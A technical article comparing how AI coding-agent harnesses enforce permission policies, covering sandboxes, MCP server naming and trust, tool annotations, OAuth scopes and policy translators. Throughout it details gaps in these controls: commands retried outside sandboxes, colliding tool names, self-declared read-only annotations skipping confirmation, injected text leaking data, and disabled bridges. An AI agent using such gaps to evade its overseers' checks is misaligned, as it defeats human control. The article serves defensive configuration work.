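Permission profiles are Codex's newer alternative to its sandbox modes. Each file entry in a profile is set to `read`, `write` or `deny`. An entry for a more specific path takes precedence over a broader one, and `write` overrides `read` for the same path. Users can write a profile from scratch or extend one of the built-in profiles, `:read-only` and `:workspace`. OpenAI recommends extending one, because the new profile then keeps protections such as the read-only `.codex` folder.

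Codex normally ignores a profile and uses the older settings if any loaded configuration file contains `sandbox_mode`. One such line left in another file could therefore stop a new profile from blocking `.env` files. The exception is an administrator's list of permitted profiles, which makes Codex use profiles.

An empty network list can also mean different things in different harnesses. In Claude Code, an empty `allowedDomains` list means that no host is approved in advance. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a setting with the same name in Snowflake's coding agent, where an empty list allows every host that the user hasn't denied. A translator that copied the empty list from Claude Code to Snowflake's agent would allow access to hosts that the user never approved.

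### Line 1: three ways to read `.env`

In Claude Code, a deny rule for `.env` stops the file tool and `cat .env`, but it stops a script from reading the file only if the sandbox is on. The table also shows what the sandbox stops without the rule, assuming every command runs inside it.

| Protection | File tool | `cat .env` | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rule, sandbox off | stopped | stopped | not stopped |
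| Sandbox on its default settings, no rule | not stopped | not stopped | not stopped |
| Sandbox with its own `denyRead` entry, no rule | not stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Deny rule, sandbox on | stopped | stopped | stopped |

Turning the sandbox on doesn't protect `.env`, because a sandboxed command can still read nearly everything. Adding the file to the sandbox's `denyRead` list stops commands from reading it, but the file tool ignores that list. The deny rule works better because Claude Code applies it to both commands and the file tool.

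Devin's command-line version uses a similar design. It hides any path covered by a read-deny rule from sandboxed commands, and later approvals can't reveal that path during the session. This design is easier to translate than two separate lists that someone has to keep consistent.

Full protection can also break the team's tests. Many test suites load a database password or an access key from `.env`. A rule alone stops the model from reading the file directly but lets the tests open it. Adding the sandbox makes the tests fail, because it restricts them in the same way as a script the model has just written. Before choosing, the team has to decide whether line 1 covers what the model reads or what any program the model starts can read.

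Claude Code and Copilot partly get around this with credential masking. A sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead of the real key, and a local proxy substitutes the real one in requests to approved hosts. Both harnesses can mask environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts. Claude Code can also mask files on Linux, but on a Mac it blocks access to them instead. Masking helps with an access key for a web service, but probably not with a database password, because most database drivers don't use the proxy.

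In Codex, a profile entry that denies `**/*.env` stops both `cat` and the script from accessing matching files while they run in the sandbox. But a command that Codex's rules allow runs outside the sandbox, so line 2 creates an exception to line 1 for any script that `git` starts.

Copilot's path settings don't accept wildcards, so the team has to list every `.env` file or deny its whole folder. Each file should also exist before the team blocks it. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* explains that if a user blocks `.env` before creating it, Copilot CLI makes a directory with that name and leaves it there.

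Zed's path rules can't express line 1, and its sandbox doesn't help, because sandboxed commands can read most of the disk.

### Line 4: refusing `curl` and closing the network

In Claude Code, a deny rule for `curl` and a closed network protect against different things:

| Protection | `curl` to a website | Script that contacts a website | Built-in web tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rule for `curl`, sandbox off | refused | connects | follows its own rules |
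| Sandbox with an empty, strict host list | starts but can't connect | can't connect | follows its own rules |
| Both | refused | can't connect | follows its own rules |
| Both, plus a deny rule for the web tool | refused | can't connect | unavailable |

"Strict" refers to the `strictAllowlist` setting. Without it, Claude Code asks the user before connecting to a new host. In auto mode, the reviewing model judges the host instead, and in `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code connects without asking. Local MCP servers and hooks keep full network access even with the setup in the last row.

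A deny rule on `curl` refuses even `curl --version`, which sends nothing, while a sandbox that blocks network access lets it run. Blocking the network suits a team that wants to keep data on the machine, but it also stops the tests from downloading what they need.

Without a rule against `curl`, the sandboxes' defaults give different results for the same request. A sandboxed `curl https://github.com` connects in VS Code and Cursor but needs approval in Codex, Zed and Claude Code's Manual mode. Cursor's built-in allowlist includes `github.com` among its nearly one hundred entries, most of which are for package managers and language tools. Anthropic cites allowing `github.com` as an example of a broad permission that could let data leak out.

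In Claude Code, permission rules for the web tool can also change the sandbox's network limits. If a user allows `WebFetch(domain:example.com)`, sandboxed commands can reach `example.com` too. An allow rule for `WebFetch` with no domain lets the tool fetch any page but leaves the sandbox's list of allowed domains unchanged, so it gives sandboxed commands less access than the rule for a single domain.

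Codex controls web search separately from network access for commands. In June 2026, its search tool by default used an index maintained by OpenAI, so the agent could look things up even though its commands had no network access.

Some sandboxes can distinguish between programs. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, from a preview release, has network rules that apply only to named programs. Python and its package installers can reach one group of addresses, and `curl`, `wget` and VS Code's own server can reach another. Such a policy could come closer to the wording of line 4 than a plain host list, but it would still need to cover other programs if the purpose were to keep data on the machine.

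### Could a common sandbox make rule differences harmless?

Several companies present sandboxes as more dependable than prompts or as something other agents could share. Zed argues that no one has solved the problem of getting agents to judge what a user would want, and that until someone does, "sandboxing is the best way to constrain an agent's behavior". Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* invites people who build other agents to use its open-source sandbox code. The strongest version of this idea would be that rule differences stop mattering once every harness runs in the same sandbox. It needs four premises:

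1. One sandbox can enclose each harness and everything it starts.
2. The same settings have the same effect on every machine.
3. No rule or approval lets a process leave.
4. The policy is only about access to files and networks.

One sandbox can enclose everything if the team runs the whole harness inside a container or virtual machine. The built-in sandboxes cover mainly shell commands, but a container or virtual machine also restricts the file tools, MCP servers and hooks, as Anthropic notes.

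Tools for this already exist. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* describes one file that covers the file system, the account the agent runs under and the network. Docker's *Policies* describes network rules that a user can apply to all Docker sandboxes with one command. Docker blocks outbound web traffic unless a rule allows it.

Everything the harness needs has to be available inside an outer sandbox, including its login details and a connection to the model's provider. The outer sandbox may also interfere with the harness's own sandbox. Codex's Linux sandbox can fail inside a container, and in that case OpenAI advises turning off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then send out anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

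The built-in sandboxes don't meet the condition that the same settings work the same way everywhere, as the local network setting showed. A shared Linux container would remove most of the differences between operating systems, but developers would have to move their tools into it.

Microsoft's treatment of other harnesses in VS Code suggests that harnesses now have little in common. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* says that the Claude and Codex harnesses can't enforce the controls an organisation sets for Copilot. When those controls apply, VS Code disables both harnesses unless an administrator makes an exception, and even then they don't enforce those restrictions.

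**No process can leave the sandbox.** Most of the built-in sandboxes fail this condition by default. This is by design, because some legitimate commands don't work inside them. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model can ask to retry it outside, and a matching allow rule approves the retry without a prompt. Line 2 therefore lets `git` commands leave the sandbox on a second attempt in Claude Code, whereas Codex runs them outside it from the start.

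In Cursor's Auto-review mode, a reviewing model checks commands before they are rerun outside the sandbox, while its Run Everything mode has no sandbox. Copilot asks the user, who can also turn the sandbox off for the rest of the session. Administrators can disable the retry in Claude Code and the bypass in Copilot. Unless they do, a harness's rules and prompts still help determine which processes the sandbox limits, so differences between rules matter again. A container that the harness cannot change avoids this problem.

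Even a perfect sandbox can't replace the whole policy, because the policy covers more than files and networks. Line 3 requires a prompt before `git push`. A sandbox can block or allow the Git server, but `git fetch` and `git push` contact the same server, and the team wants a prompt only for the push. Claude Code and Zed do ask about new hosts, but once the user has approved a host for the session, later pushes to it don't trigger that question.

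Turning on a sandbox can remove the prompt that line 3 requires. According to the older Anthropic page, when Claude Code approved sandboxed commands automatically, ask rules applied only to commands that couldn't run in the sandbox. By October 2026 this had changed, and an ask rule for `git push` now produces a prompt inside the sandbox too. But an ask rule covering every shell command does so only in plan mode.

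The problem may remain in VS Code. Microsoft acknowledges that Copilot sessions there can approve sandboxed commands before checking the terminal rules. A Git push could then run without a prompt if the network is open and Git's credentials are available inside the sandbox.

A network proxy can enforce finer limits if it can parse the traffic. For Claude Code on the web, Anthropic built one that inspects Git operations and can check, for example, that a push goes only to the permitted branch. Because the proxy evaluates individual requests, this check amounts to a permission rule enforced at a different point, and someone still has to define what the rule means.

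Line 5 has the same difficulty. Searching the issue tracker and closing an issue may both be requests to the same server, and the issue is closed on a machine the sandbox doesn't control. The tracker can enforce the distinction between them if it offers search-only credentials. Giving every harness the same search-only credential would do more to enforce line 5 than giving them all the same sandbox.

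## How MCP servers are named and trusted

Most teams will probably try to enforce line 5 of the example policy with a permission rule before they set up a search-only credential. Unlike rules about `git`, rules about MCP tools have the weakness of referring to the server by a name that somebody chose while setting it up.

A shortened version of Anthropic's example for adding a server to Claude Code is `claude mcp add airtable -- npx -y airtable-mcp-server`. The word before the double dash is the server's name, and the text after it is the command that Claude Code runs to start the server. The user can pair any name with any command. In Gemini CLI and Cursor, the name is a key in a settings file. If a developer connects a test copy of the tracker and also names it `issue_tracker`, the team's rules apply to the test copy.

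A server also reports its own name, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July, two servers may report the same name, and harnesses shouldn't rely on it to tell them apart.

To move line 5 to another harness, the team therefore has to copy both the rule and the server definition that gives the name its meaning. Even then, the rule only determines whether the model may call a tool. It doesn't cover three other kinds of trust: whether the harness may start or connect to the server, whether it relies on the server's descriptions of its tools, and whether the server checks who is calling.

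### One tool, several names

Two servers may each offer a tool named `search`, because the specification calls for unique tool names only within one server. It suggests that harnesses add a server identifier to the name, which they do in different ways. The OpenCode entry below applies to version 2, and the pages for Gemini CLI, Cursor and Docker Agent are undated.

| Harness | Name of the tracker's search tool in a rule |
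|---|---|
| Claude Code | `mcp__issue_tracker__search` |
| Gemini CLI | `mcp_issue_tracker_search`, or separate `mcpName` and `toolName` fields |
| OpenCode | `issue_tracker_search` |
| Docker Agent | `issue_tracker_search` |
| Cursor's editor | `issue_tracker:search` |

A single underscore is a poor separator because both names can contain one. A tool `search` on the server `issue_tracker` and a tool `tracker_search` on a server `issue` get the same combined name:

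`issue_tracker` + `_` + `search` = `issue` + `_` + `tracker_search`

An OpenCode rule that allows `issue_tracker_search` would therefore allow both tools. Few teams will have two such servers, but Gemini CLI can misparse the name even with one, because the example policy's server name, `issue_tracker`, contains an underscore. Google says its policy parser splits the combined name at the first underscore after `mcp_`, so it parses `mcp_issue_tracker_search` as the tool `tracker_search` on the server `issue`. Google warns that wildcard rules and security policies can then "fail silently", and tells users not to put underscores in server names.

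Claude Code's double underscore makes confusion rarer but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic gives the example of a server named `reports__v2`. The allow rule `mcp__reports__v2` doesn't match that server's tools, because Claude Code interprets it as a rule for a server named `reports`. As a deny or ask rule, `mcp__reports__v2` covers every tool of `reports__v2`, and so does the shorter `mcp__reports`. Claude Code thus cautiously interprets ambiguous names narrowly when granting access and broadly when restricting it. As a result, a deny rule for the `reports` server also blocks `reports__v2`. The user can avoid this by denying the tools of `reports` one at a time or renaming a server.

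Cursor's colon is the clearest of the five separators because the specification's recommended characters for tool names don't include it. But Cursor ignores letter case in these entries, as Docker Agent does in its patterns, although the specification recommends treating tool names as case-sensitive.

Harnesses may also change a name before matching it. Claude Code replaces dots and spaces in a server's name with underscores, so servers configured as `my.server` and `my_server` would apparently get the same prefix. OpenCode replaces unsupported characters in both server and tool names. Gemini CLI shortens tool names longer than 63 characters by replacing the middle with three dots, according to Google's *MCP servers with Gemini CLI*. If two configured servers share a name and each offers a tool with the same name, the tool that Gemini CLI registers last overwrites the other. A rule written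 for the first server's tool would then apply to the second server's.

In Claude Code, a tool's name also depends on how its server was added. If a user adds the issue tracker directly, its tools begin with `mcp__issue_tracker__`. If it comes in a plugin, the prefix includes the plugin's name. If Claude Code fetches it as a connector from claude.ai, the prefix starts with `mcp__claude_ai_`. One tracker can therefore have three sets of tool names, and a deny rule for one set doesn't cover the others.

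Claude Code warns at startup about a deny or ask rule that matches no known tool, unless the tool name in the rule contains an underscore. Every MCP tool name in Claude Code contains several underscores, so a deny rule that misspells one of these names doesn't trigger the warning.

### Line 5 in practice

OpenCode expresses line 5 in two rules:

```json
{ "action": "issue_tracker_*", "resource": "*", "effect": "deny" },
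{ "action": "issue_tracker_search", "resource": "*", "effect": "allow" }
```

The last matching rule wins, so the agent can search the tracker but can't use its other tools. MCP servers can also offer resources, which are documents or data that the agent reads without calling one of the server's tools. OpenCode controls access to resources through a separate action, `opencode_read_mcp_resource`. OpenCode's base policy allows every action, so the agent can still read any resources the tracker offers unless the team adds a third rule.

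Gemini CLI needs two rules as well, after the team renames the server:

```toml
[[rule]]
mcpName = "issue-tracker"
toolName = "search"
decision = "allow"
priority = 200

[[rule]]
mcpName = "issue-tracker"
decision = "deny"
priority = 100
```

Google's examples include a rule with priority 200 that allows one server's `search` tool and a rule with priority 500 that denies a whole server. If someone copied both and filled in the same server name, the deny rule would take precedence and block `search` too.

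Gemini CLI can also apply the restriction in the server's definition. If the definition has an `includeTools` list containing only `search`, the server's other tools aren't available. This blocks them more reliably because it doesn't depend on priorities, but a translator that reads only policy files would miss it.

Claude Code can't express the line in two rules, for the same reason that it can't deny `aws` and allow `aws s3 ls`. A deny rule for `mcp__issue_tracker__*` blocks the search as well, whatever the allow rules contain. The team has two options:

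- **Name the other tools.** A deny rule for `mcp__issue_tracker__close_issue` hides that tool from the model, and a pattern such as `mcp__issue_tracker__delete_*` covers a family of tools. The list can go out of date, because the specification lets a server's tools change over time. A tool that the tracker's makers add next month won't be on the list.
- **Allow the search and leave the rest to a default.** The permission mode then decides about the other tools, as it does for the other `aws` commands.

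A hook could refuse everything from the server except `search`, including tools added later, though it fails open unless the team configures it otherwise.

Docker Agent has the same limitation because it also checks deny rules first. If the team writes only an allow rule for `issue_tracker_search`, the session's safety mode determines whether the other tools run. The `restricted` mode comes closest to line 5, since it refuses most calls that no rule allows. But it still runs calls that Docker considers safe, including calls to tools the server marks as read-only. A `list_issues` tool marked read-only would run, although line 5 refuses it.

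In Cursor's editor, the team can put `issue_tracker:search` on the list of tools that run without approval. Cursor's `permissions.json` file has no deny list, so the run mode determines how Cursor handles all other tools.

| Harness and setting | Rules | `search` | `close_issue` |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | deny all, then allow `search` | runs | refuses |
| Gemini CLI, server renamed | deny all at 100, allow `search` at 200 | runs | refuses |
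| Claude Code, Manual mode | allow `search` | runs | asks |
| Claude Code, `dontAsk` mode | allow `search` | runs | refuses |
| Docker Agent, `restricted` mode | allow `search` | runs | refuses, unless the server marks it read-only |
| Cursor's editor | allow `search` | runs | depends on the run mode |

An organisation's settings can change the Claude Code rows. If an administrator has set a claude.ai connector's tool to "ask" and the setting reaches the session, Claude Code prompts on every call, even if the user has an allow rule or has chosen `bypassPermissions`. In `dontAsk` mode, it refuses the call instead, so it would block the search that line 5 is supposed to allow.

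Renaming the server only for Gemini CLI would leave the team with two names for one server. OpenCode might also replace a hyphen, and its documentation doesn't list which characters it replaces. A name made only of letters, such as `issuetracker`, avoids the problem in all five harnesses. The team then has to update every rule and hook that uses the old name.

The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't require this or any other way of involving the user. A harness can therefore run every MCP call that matches no permission rule without asking the user, as OpenCode does by default, and still conform.

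### Permission to start a server

Starting a local server requires more trust than calling one of its tools, because the server is a program on the user's computer that can act as soon as it starts, even if the model never calls it. A permission rule for a tool such as `close_issue` doesn't restrict what the server does on its own. Google's Gemini CLI reduces one risk by removing environment variables that look like keys or passwords before it starts a server, unless the user has listed them in that server's definition.

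A project's repository can define MCP servers, so harnesses need some protection against definitions from strangers. Anthropic says Claude Code shows a server from a project's `.mcp.json` file as "Pending approval" until the user approves it. Codex ignores a project's configuration until the user trusts the project, which presumably covers any servers defined there. In Gemini CLI, `mcp.allowed` and `mcp.excluded` list the servers that the harness may and may not connect to. A server definition can also set `trust` to `true`, which lets the harness call all of that server's tools without confirmation. A user can do nearly the same by choosing to always allow the server when a confirmation prompt appears.

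Both of Gemini CLI's lists identify servers by their configured names. Anthropic documents a similar option for organisations that use Claude Code, but warns that such an entry "is not a security control", because a user can give any server any name. Claude Code also supports two stronger kinds of entry. A `serverCommand` entry must match the server's command and arguments exactly and in order, while a `serverUrl` entry matches a remote server's address. Once an allowlist contains a `serverUrl` entry, every remote server that Claude Code checks against the list must match a `serverUrl` entry.

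These entries identify a server much better than a label does, but not perfectly. The command `npx -y airtable-mcp-server` names a package without a version, so the code it runs may change when the package's makers publish an update. Claude Code also doesn't compare the environment variables a server starts with, and Anthropic advises administrators who want to keep those variables fixed to define the server themselves.

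An administrator can do that in two ways. If the organisation installs a `managed-mcp.json` file, Claude Code loads only the servers in that file, apart from a few exceptions that the administrator can permit. With the `managedMcpServers` setting, available since version 2.1.259, the organisation supplies remote servers and users keep their own. If a user has saved a server with the same name as a supplied one, Claude Code uses the supplied one. For line 5, this does more than an allowlist because it ties the name in the rule to a known address. A user can still substitute another server for a single run if the organisation's allowlist permits it.

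Locking the permission rules doesn't lock the list of servers. Claude Code has a separate setting that makes the organisation's server allowlist the only one that applies. Without that setting, users can extend the allowlist in their own files. A company that locked only the permission rules would control what `mcp__issue_tracker__search` is allowed to do but not which program has that name.

### Whether to believe a tool's description

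Servers can attach annotations to their tools, which describe what each tool does. Model Context Protocol (2026), a blog post from March by the protocol's maintainers, explains the four that bear on risk and what a harness should assume if a server leaves one out:

| Annotation | What "true" claims | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | true |
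| `idempotentHint` | repeating the same call is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with outside systems or people | true |

The defaults are cautious, so a tool without annotations counts as risky in every respect. The maintainers report that many servers provide no annotations and that harnesses vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Annotations look useful for a portable policy. A team could write "allow the tracker's read-only tools" without knowing their names, and the rule would cover new read-only tools too. Gemini CLI supports this with the condition `toolAnnotations = { readOnlyHint = true }`, which a rule can combine with a server's name.

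A condition on tool annotations is safer in an allow rule than in a deny rule. Google says that a rule with such a condition matches if the listed values are present in the tool's annotations. An allow rule for `readOnlyHint = true` therefore does not match an unannotated tool, as it should not. But if Google's wording is taken literally, a deny rule for `destructiveHint = true` does not match that tool either, even though the protocol treats unannotated tools as destructive by default.

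The larger problem is that the server writes its own annotations. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a harness could use information it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted harnesses to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification requires harnesses to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each harness decides which servers to trust. According to the maintainers, most harnesses treat a server as trusted once it is installed, so someone who approves a server's launch may also be accepting all of its tool annotations.

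If a Gemini CLI rule allows read-only tools from one named server that the company runs, a false annotation is probably just a bug. If the rule names no server, any server can exempt its tools from confirmation by marking them read-only. Docker Agent relies on the same annotation when it approves read-only tools by default. A team that wants consistent confirmation prompts across harnesses would do better to list tools by name in its rules than to rely on the annotation.

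Even an accurate annotation describes only one tool. The maintainers cite the "lethal trifecta", developer Simon Willison's term for an agent having access to private data, reading untrusted content and being able to send information out. Hostile text can then cause the model to leak the data. If outsiders can file bug reports, even a search of the tracker brings their text into a session that may also have access to the team's source code. `openWorldHint` gives some warning of this, but a per-tool rule like line 5 can't depend on which other tools the session has.

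Five proposals for new annotations were open in March, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data. The charter of the Model Context Protocol group working on them still lists how annotations should interact with trust as an open question. The maintainers say that a policy that needs a guarantee belongs in authorization, network controls or a sandbox rather than in an annotation.

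### What the server checks for itself

The server can refuse a call no matter what the harness allowed. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines how a remote server can check its callers, using the OAuth standard that many websites use for sign-in. Typically, it works like this:

1. The harness contacts the server without a credential. The server replies that it needs one, says where to get it, and can name the scopes required. A scope is a named permission, such as `files:read`.
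2. The harness opens a browser, where the user signs in and approves the request.
3. The sign-in service issues a token for that one server, which it identifies by its web address.
4. The harness sends the token with every request, and the server must reject tokens meant for anyone else.
5. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server should refuse it and name the missing scope. The harness can then ask the user to approve more.

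In the third step, the address in the token request identifies the service, which the server's name can't do. A token for the company's tracker therefore doesn't work for another server that a developer has also named `issue_tracker`.

If the tracker offers a search-only scope, this mechanism enforces line 5 in every harness that uses such a token. The specification also lets a server base its list of tools on the caller's scopes, so the model might never see `close_issue`. However, the fifth step can loosen the restriction. If a user approves a later request for more scopes, the agent gets the other tools, and the harness's own permission rules matter again. An organisation could prevent this by barring its developers' accounts from obtaining the wider scope.

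The mechanism applies only to connections over HTTP. Under the specification, a local server that communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from the environment instead. A local tracker server therefore usually has whatever access its key gives it, and to limit that access the team has to create a restricted key at the tracker. Signing in also requires a browser. Google notes that this doesn't work in a headless environment, so a build server needs another kind of credential.

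Authorization is also optional, even for remote servers. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), a vendor blog post, cites a May 2026 measurement by Zhou and colleagues. Of the 7,973 remote servers they found running, 40.55% let callers reach their tools without signing in. Some of those servers may offer only public information, which a sign-in would do little to protect. But when a server accepts calls from anyone, the harness's rules are the only check on what the agent does with it.

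A company can also put a check between the harness and the server. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the July specification, says that HTTP requests must now carry the tool's name in a header, a labelled line that a gateway can read without parsing the rest of the request. A gateway in front of the tracker could pass calls to `search` and refuse the others, for every harness. The header contains the tool's own name, with no prefix from anyone's settings file, so naming differences between harnesses don't affect the rule. The gateway controls only the traffic that goes through it, so the company must also stop developers from reaching the tracker directly.

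## What existing translators preserve and lose

Several developers have built translators that apply one shared policy in many harnesses, using one of two designs. A converter, such as dotai, agent-perms or agentseam's `permissions` command, writes each harness's own settings file, and the harness enforces those settings with its own parser and combining rule. A bridge, such as Clash, registers a hook in every harness, and each hook sends its tool calls to a single program that makes the decision.

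A converter has to account for every difference in patterns, combining rules and defaults. A bridge applies the same patterns and combining rule everywhere, but it can decide only the calls that a harness sends to its hooks, and the harness has to be able to process the reply. One policy file can serve both designs. For example, pi-perms, an extension for the open-source harness Pi, enforces agent-perms' shared file on live calls.

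### One conversion, step by step

agentseam's developers work through two rules in their documentation for version 0.5.0. One of them is line 4 of the example policy.

1. The user runs `agentseam permissions` with the rules `deny:shell:curl *` and `allow:shell:npm test`. Each consists of a decision, a kind of tool and a pattern.
2. For Claude Code, agentseam puts `Bash(curl *)` in the deny list and `Bash(npm test)` in the allow list.
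3. For VS Code, it sets `npm test` to `true` in the map of terminal commands.
4. It can't express the `curl` ban in that map, so it leaves the rule out, prints the reason and exits with an error code.

The refusal is correct, because the nearest setting, `"curl": false`, would only require approval.

agentseam's account of Gemini CLI is less reliable. The developers say that Gemini CLI keeps lists of allowed tool names, but Google's policy engine also has deny and ask rules and can match the text of a command. Barbaste and colleagues had already found policies in that newer format in Gemini CLI's July 2026 source code.

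A converter can also produce valid settings that do more than the author intended. nlsmdn, in *quickie*, a short blog post, describes a Python script that generates permission files for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode from one list. A comment in the list says that allowed commands run without prompting on every agent. The script turns `git status` into `Bash(git status:*)` for Claude Code and into this for Codex:

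`prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "status"], decision = "allow")`

In Codex, this rule also makes `git status` run outside the sandbox. Without the rule, the command would still run without a prompt on the recommended setting, but inside the sandbox. The best way to translate many allow rules for Codex is therefore to omit them.

Google's Fuchsia operating-system project has a more elaborate converter. Fuchsia's *AI Coding Agent Tooling (fx agents)* describes text files that group commands by risk, such as `read_only.txt` and `external_changes.txt`. A developer picks one of four profiles, each of which assigns a decision to every file. The default profile, for example, lets local commits run without a prompt but requires one for `git push`. The tool expands the commands into regular expressions that can detect a forced push wherever the `--force` option appears, which a Codex prefix rule can't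 do.

Fuchsia's tool also solves a problem Beckett had with overwriting saved approvals. It records which rules it wrote, so when a developer changes profiles, it replaces only those rules and keeps the developer's own.

### How much "lossless" covers

dotai reads rules from a shared file and applies the first one that matches. According to dotai's *Permissions*, an undated page, it has full support for Claude Code's rules and maps closely to OpenCode's. But neither harness uses the first match.

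For Claude Code, this difference is safe. Let *D*(*r*) be the decisions of all the rules that match call *r*. dotai returns one member of *D*(*r*), and Claude Code returns the strictest:

min *D*(*r*) ≤ any decision in *D*(*r*)

If the patterns match the same calls, the translation is therefore no more permissive than the original for any call that some rule matches, but it can lose exceptions. A translation to OpenCode has no such guarantee, because OpenCode applies the last matching rule. Suppose a dotai file asks before `git push` and then allows all `git` commands. Under dotai's own precedence rule, the user gets a prompt before the push. If the converter copies the rules to OpenCode in the same order, the push runs without a prompt. Reversing the list would fix this, but dotai's developers don't say whether the converter does that.

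dotai's account of Codex is plainly out of date. It says that Codex has only three modes for a whole session, `suggest`, `auto-edit` and `full-auto`, and no rules for individual tools. OpenAI documents rules for individual commands with three decisions, and OpenAI's repository already contained them on 11 December 2025. OpenAI has also described `--full-auto` as shorthand for a particular sandbox mode and approval policy. Without a date on dotai's page, it's impossible to tell whether the account was accurate when someone wrote it.

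dotai puts the whole Codex session in `suggest` mode if the policy contains even one deny rule, so line 4 of the example policy would affect every other line. If `suggest` mode lets the agent propose commands for a person to approve, as the name implies, the team would get prompts for the `git` commands that line 2 allows and for `curl`, which line 4 denies. The translation would then be stricter than the original about `git` but looser about `curl`, even though dotai describes it as choosing the most restrictive mode.

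agent-perms grades its own translations. In the documentation for version 5.9.5, it calls Claude Code "lossless", OpenCode and Codex "near-lossless", and a terminal agent named Crush "lossy". The shared format accepts Claude Code's rules unchanged and also checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, so "lossless" is a reasonable description of moving a Claude Code policy into it.

Converting agent-perms rules to Claude Code's format is harder. An agent-perms rule can be limited to one directory or Git branch. For example, the project's sample policy allows `npm run` commands only in folders under `packages`. Claude Code's permission rules have no documented equivalent. A converter could drop the whole rule, so the user is prompted for permission, or drop only the condition, which allows the command everywhere. The developers don't say which happens.

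The grade for Codex has the same weakness. The losses that agent-perms lists are Codex settings that the shared format can't hold, such as a policy of asking only after a command fails. They don't cover shared rules that Codex can't hold or would interpret differently. agent-perms describes its Codex output as profiles and sandbox settings in a configuration file, but Codex keeps its command rules in separate `.rules` files. So there are two possibilities:

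- The converter doesn't write command rules for Codex. Lines 2, 3 and 4 of the example policy then have no direct equivalent in the output.
- The converter does write them. Each allow rule then also lifts the sandbox for that command, unless the converter changes or omits it.

"Near-lossless" could still be accurate for a policy made up of general modes and sandbox limits, but it can't be for the example policy, which consists mostly of command rules. It's also unclear whether OpenAI's own importer preserves command rules. Barbaste and colleagues report that Codex offers to translate Claude Code's settings into its `config.toml` file, but OpenAI tells users to put command rules elsewhere.

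By default, agent-perms' command-line program writes Codex settings to `codex.toml`, but OpenAI calls the settings file `config.toml`. Codex may therefore never load the settings unless the user gives a different output path.

Even a correct setting might not work. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* (2026), a guide for the university's Codex users, reported in April that Codex could read almost any file on the computer however it was configured, even though OpenAI's documentation said reads could be restricted. OpenAI may have fixed this since, but at the time, a converter that relied on the documentation would have produced a setting that appeared to protect `.env` but, by Duke's account, didn't.

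### One live decision, step by step

A bridge makes its decision when the model requests a call. Suppose the team runs Codex with Clash, and its Clash policy allows `git` commands but asks before `git push`. According to Clash's *Multi-Agent Support* and the source code, a push goes through these steps:

1. Codex starts Clash as a hook and sends it the call as JSON.
2. Clash's Codex adapter, the part of Clash that handles Codex's formats, converts the tool's name to Clash's internal name. The internal names are Claude Code's, so the shell tool becomes `Bash`.
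3. Clash's policy engine chooses a decision without regard to which harness sent the call.
4. The adapter puts the decision into a reply for Codex.
5. Codex reads the reply and continues or blocks the call.

In the third step, Clash applies the same combining rule for every harness. *clash* (2026), the README from Clash's developer, Empathic, explains that deny always takes precedence, followed by the more specific rule, and that ask takes precedence over allow when rules are equally specific. The `git push` rule is more specific, so the result is "ask" without reordering or renumbering.

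The steps before and after this depend on Codex. Clash's Codex adapter in version 0.6.2 expects the shell tool to be named `shell`, but OpenAI's documentation gives the name as `Bash`. The rule still matches, but only because Clash leaves names it doesn't recognise unchanged and its internal name for the tool happens to be `Bash`.

The replies fit OpenAI's documentation less well:

| Clash's decision | Reply from version 0.6.2 | Format that OpenAI documents | Likely result in Codex |
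|---|---|---|---|
| allow | `"decision": "proceed"` | no output | Codex's own checks continue |
| ask | `"decision": "proceed"` | none, because Codex doesn't support "ask" here | Codex's own checks continue |
| deny | `"decision": "block"` with a `message` | `"decision": "block"` with a `reason` | unclear |
| allow, with a rewritten command | `"decision": "modify"` | `"permissionDecision": "allow"` with `updatedInput` | the original command probably runs |

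Clash therefore sends Codex the same reply for "ask" as for "allow". The team sees a prompt for `git push` only if Codex would have shown one anyway. Codex should show one when network access is off, because the push has to leave the sandbox. But if the team has also added a Codex rule that allows `git`, the push can run without a prompt.

Clash can attach a sandbox to an allow rule by rewriting the command to run through Clash's own shell. If Codex doesn't accept the change, the command runs without Clash's sandbox, though possibly inside Codex's. Clash has since reached version 0.7.2, which may handle these replies differently.

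Clash's table of tool names also has gaps. It covers eight built-in tools and has names for all eight in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, but in version 0.7.1 it had only two names for Codex, `shell` and `web_search`. Codex edits files with `apply_patch`, which isn't in the table, so a Clash rule for `edit` doesn't match those edits, and another rule or the default applies instead. According to OpenAI, Codex's hooks don't intercept web searches, so the `web_search` entry has no effect.

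The table doesn't cover MCP tools either. For line 5, Claude Code and Codex both use names like `mcp__issue_tracker__search`, so one rule might serve both, but other harnesses would need their own rules. The `clash policy check` command finds some names that belong to a single harness and suggests shared ones, but it can only suggest names in the table.

OpenAI acknowledges that Codex's hooks so far intercept only the simpler shell commands. Clash can't check calls that Codex doesn't send it, so improving Clash's policy engine wouldn't close this gap.

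A bridge also concentrates the risk in one program. If Clash can't compile a policy, it blocks every action. But a user can disable Clash by setting a variable, and Empathic says the session then has no policy enforcement, sandbox or prompts. The uninstaller removes Claude Code's bypass setting, which suggests Clash normally turns it on and handles prompting itself. If so, someone who disables Clash without uninstalling it has less protection than someone who never installed it.

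In late March 2026, Clash's repository had 24 stars. Its README listed only Claude Code as "Supported" and the other five harnesses as "Protocol ready", meaning that adapters and extension packages existed for them. *Multi-Agent Support*, however, lists all six as supported.

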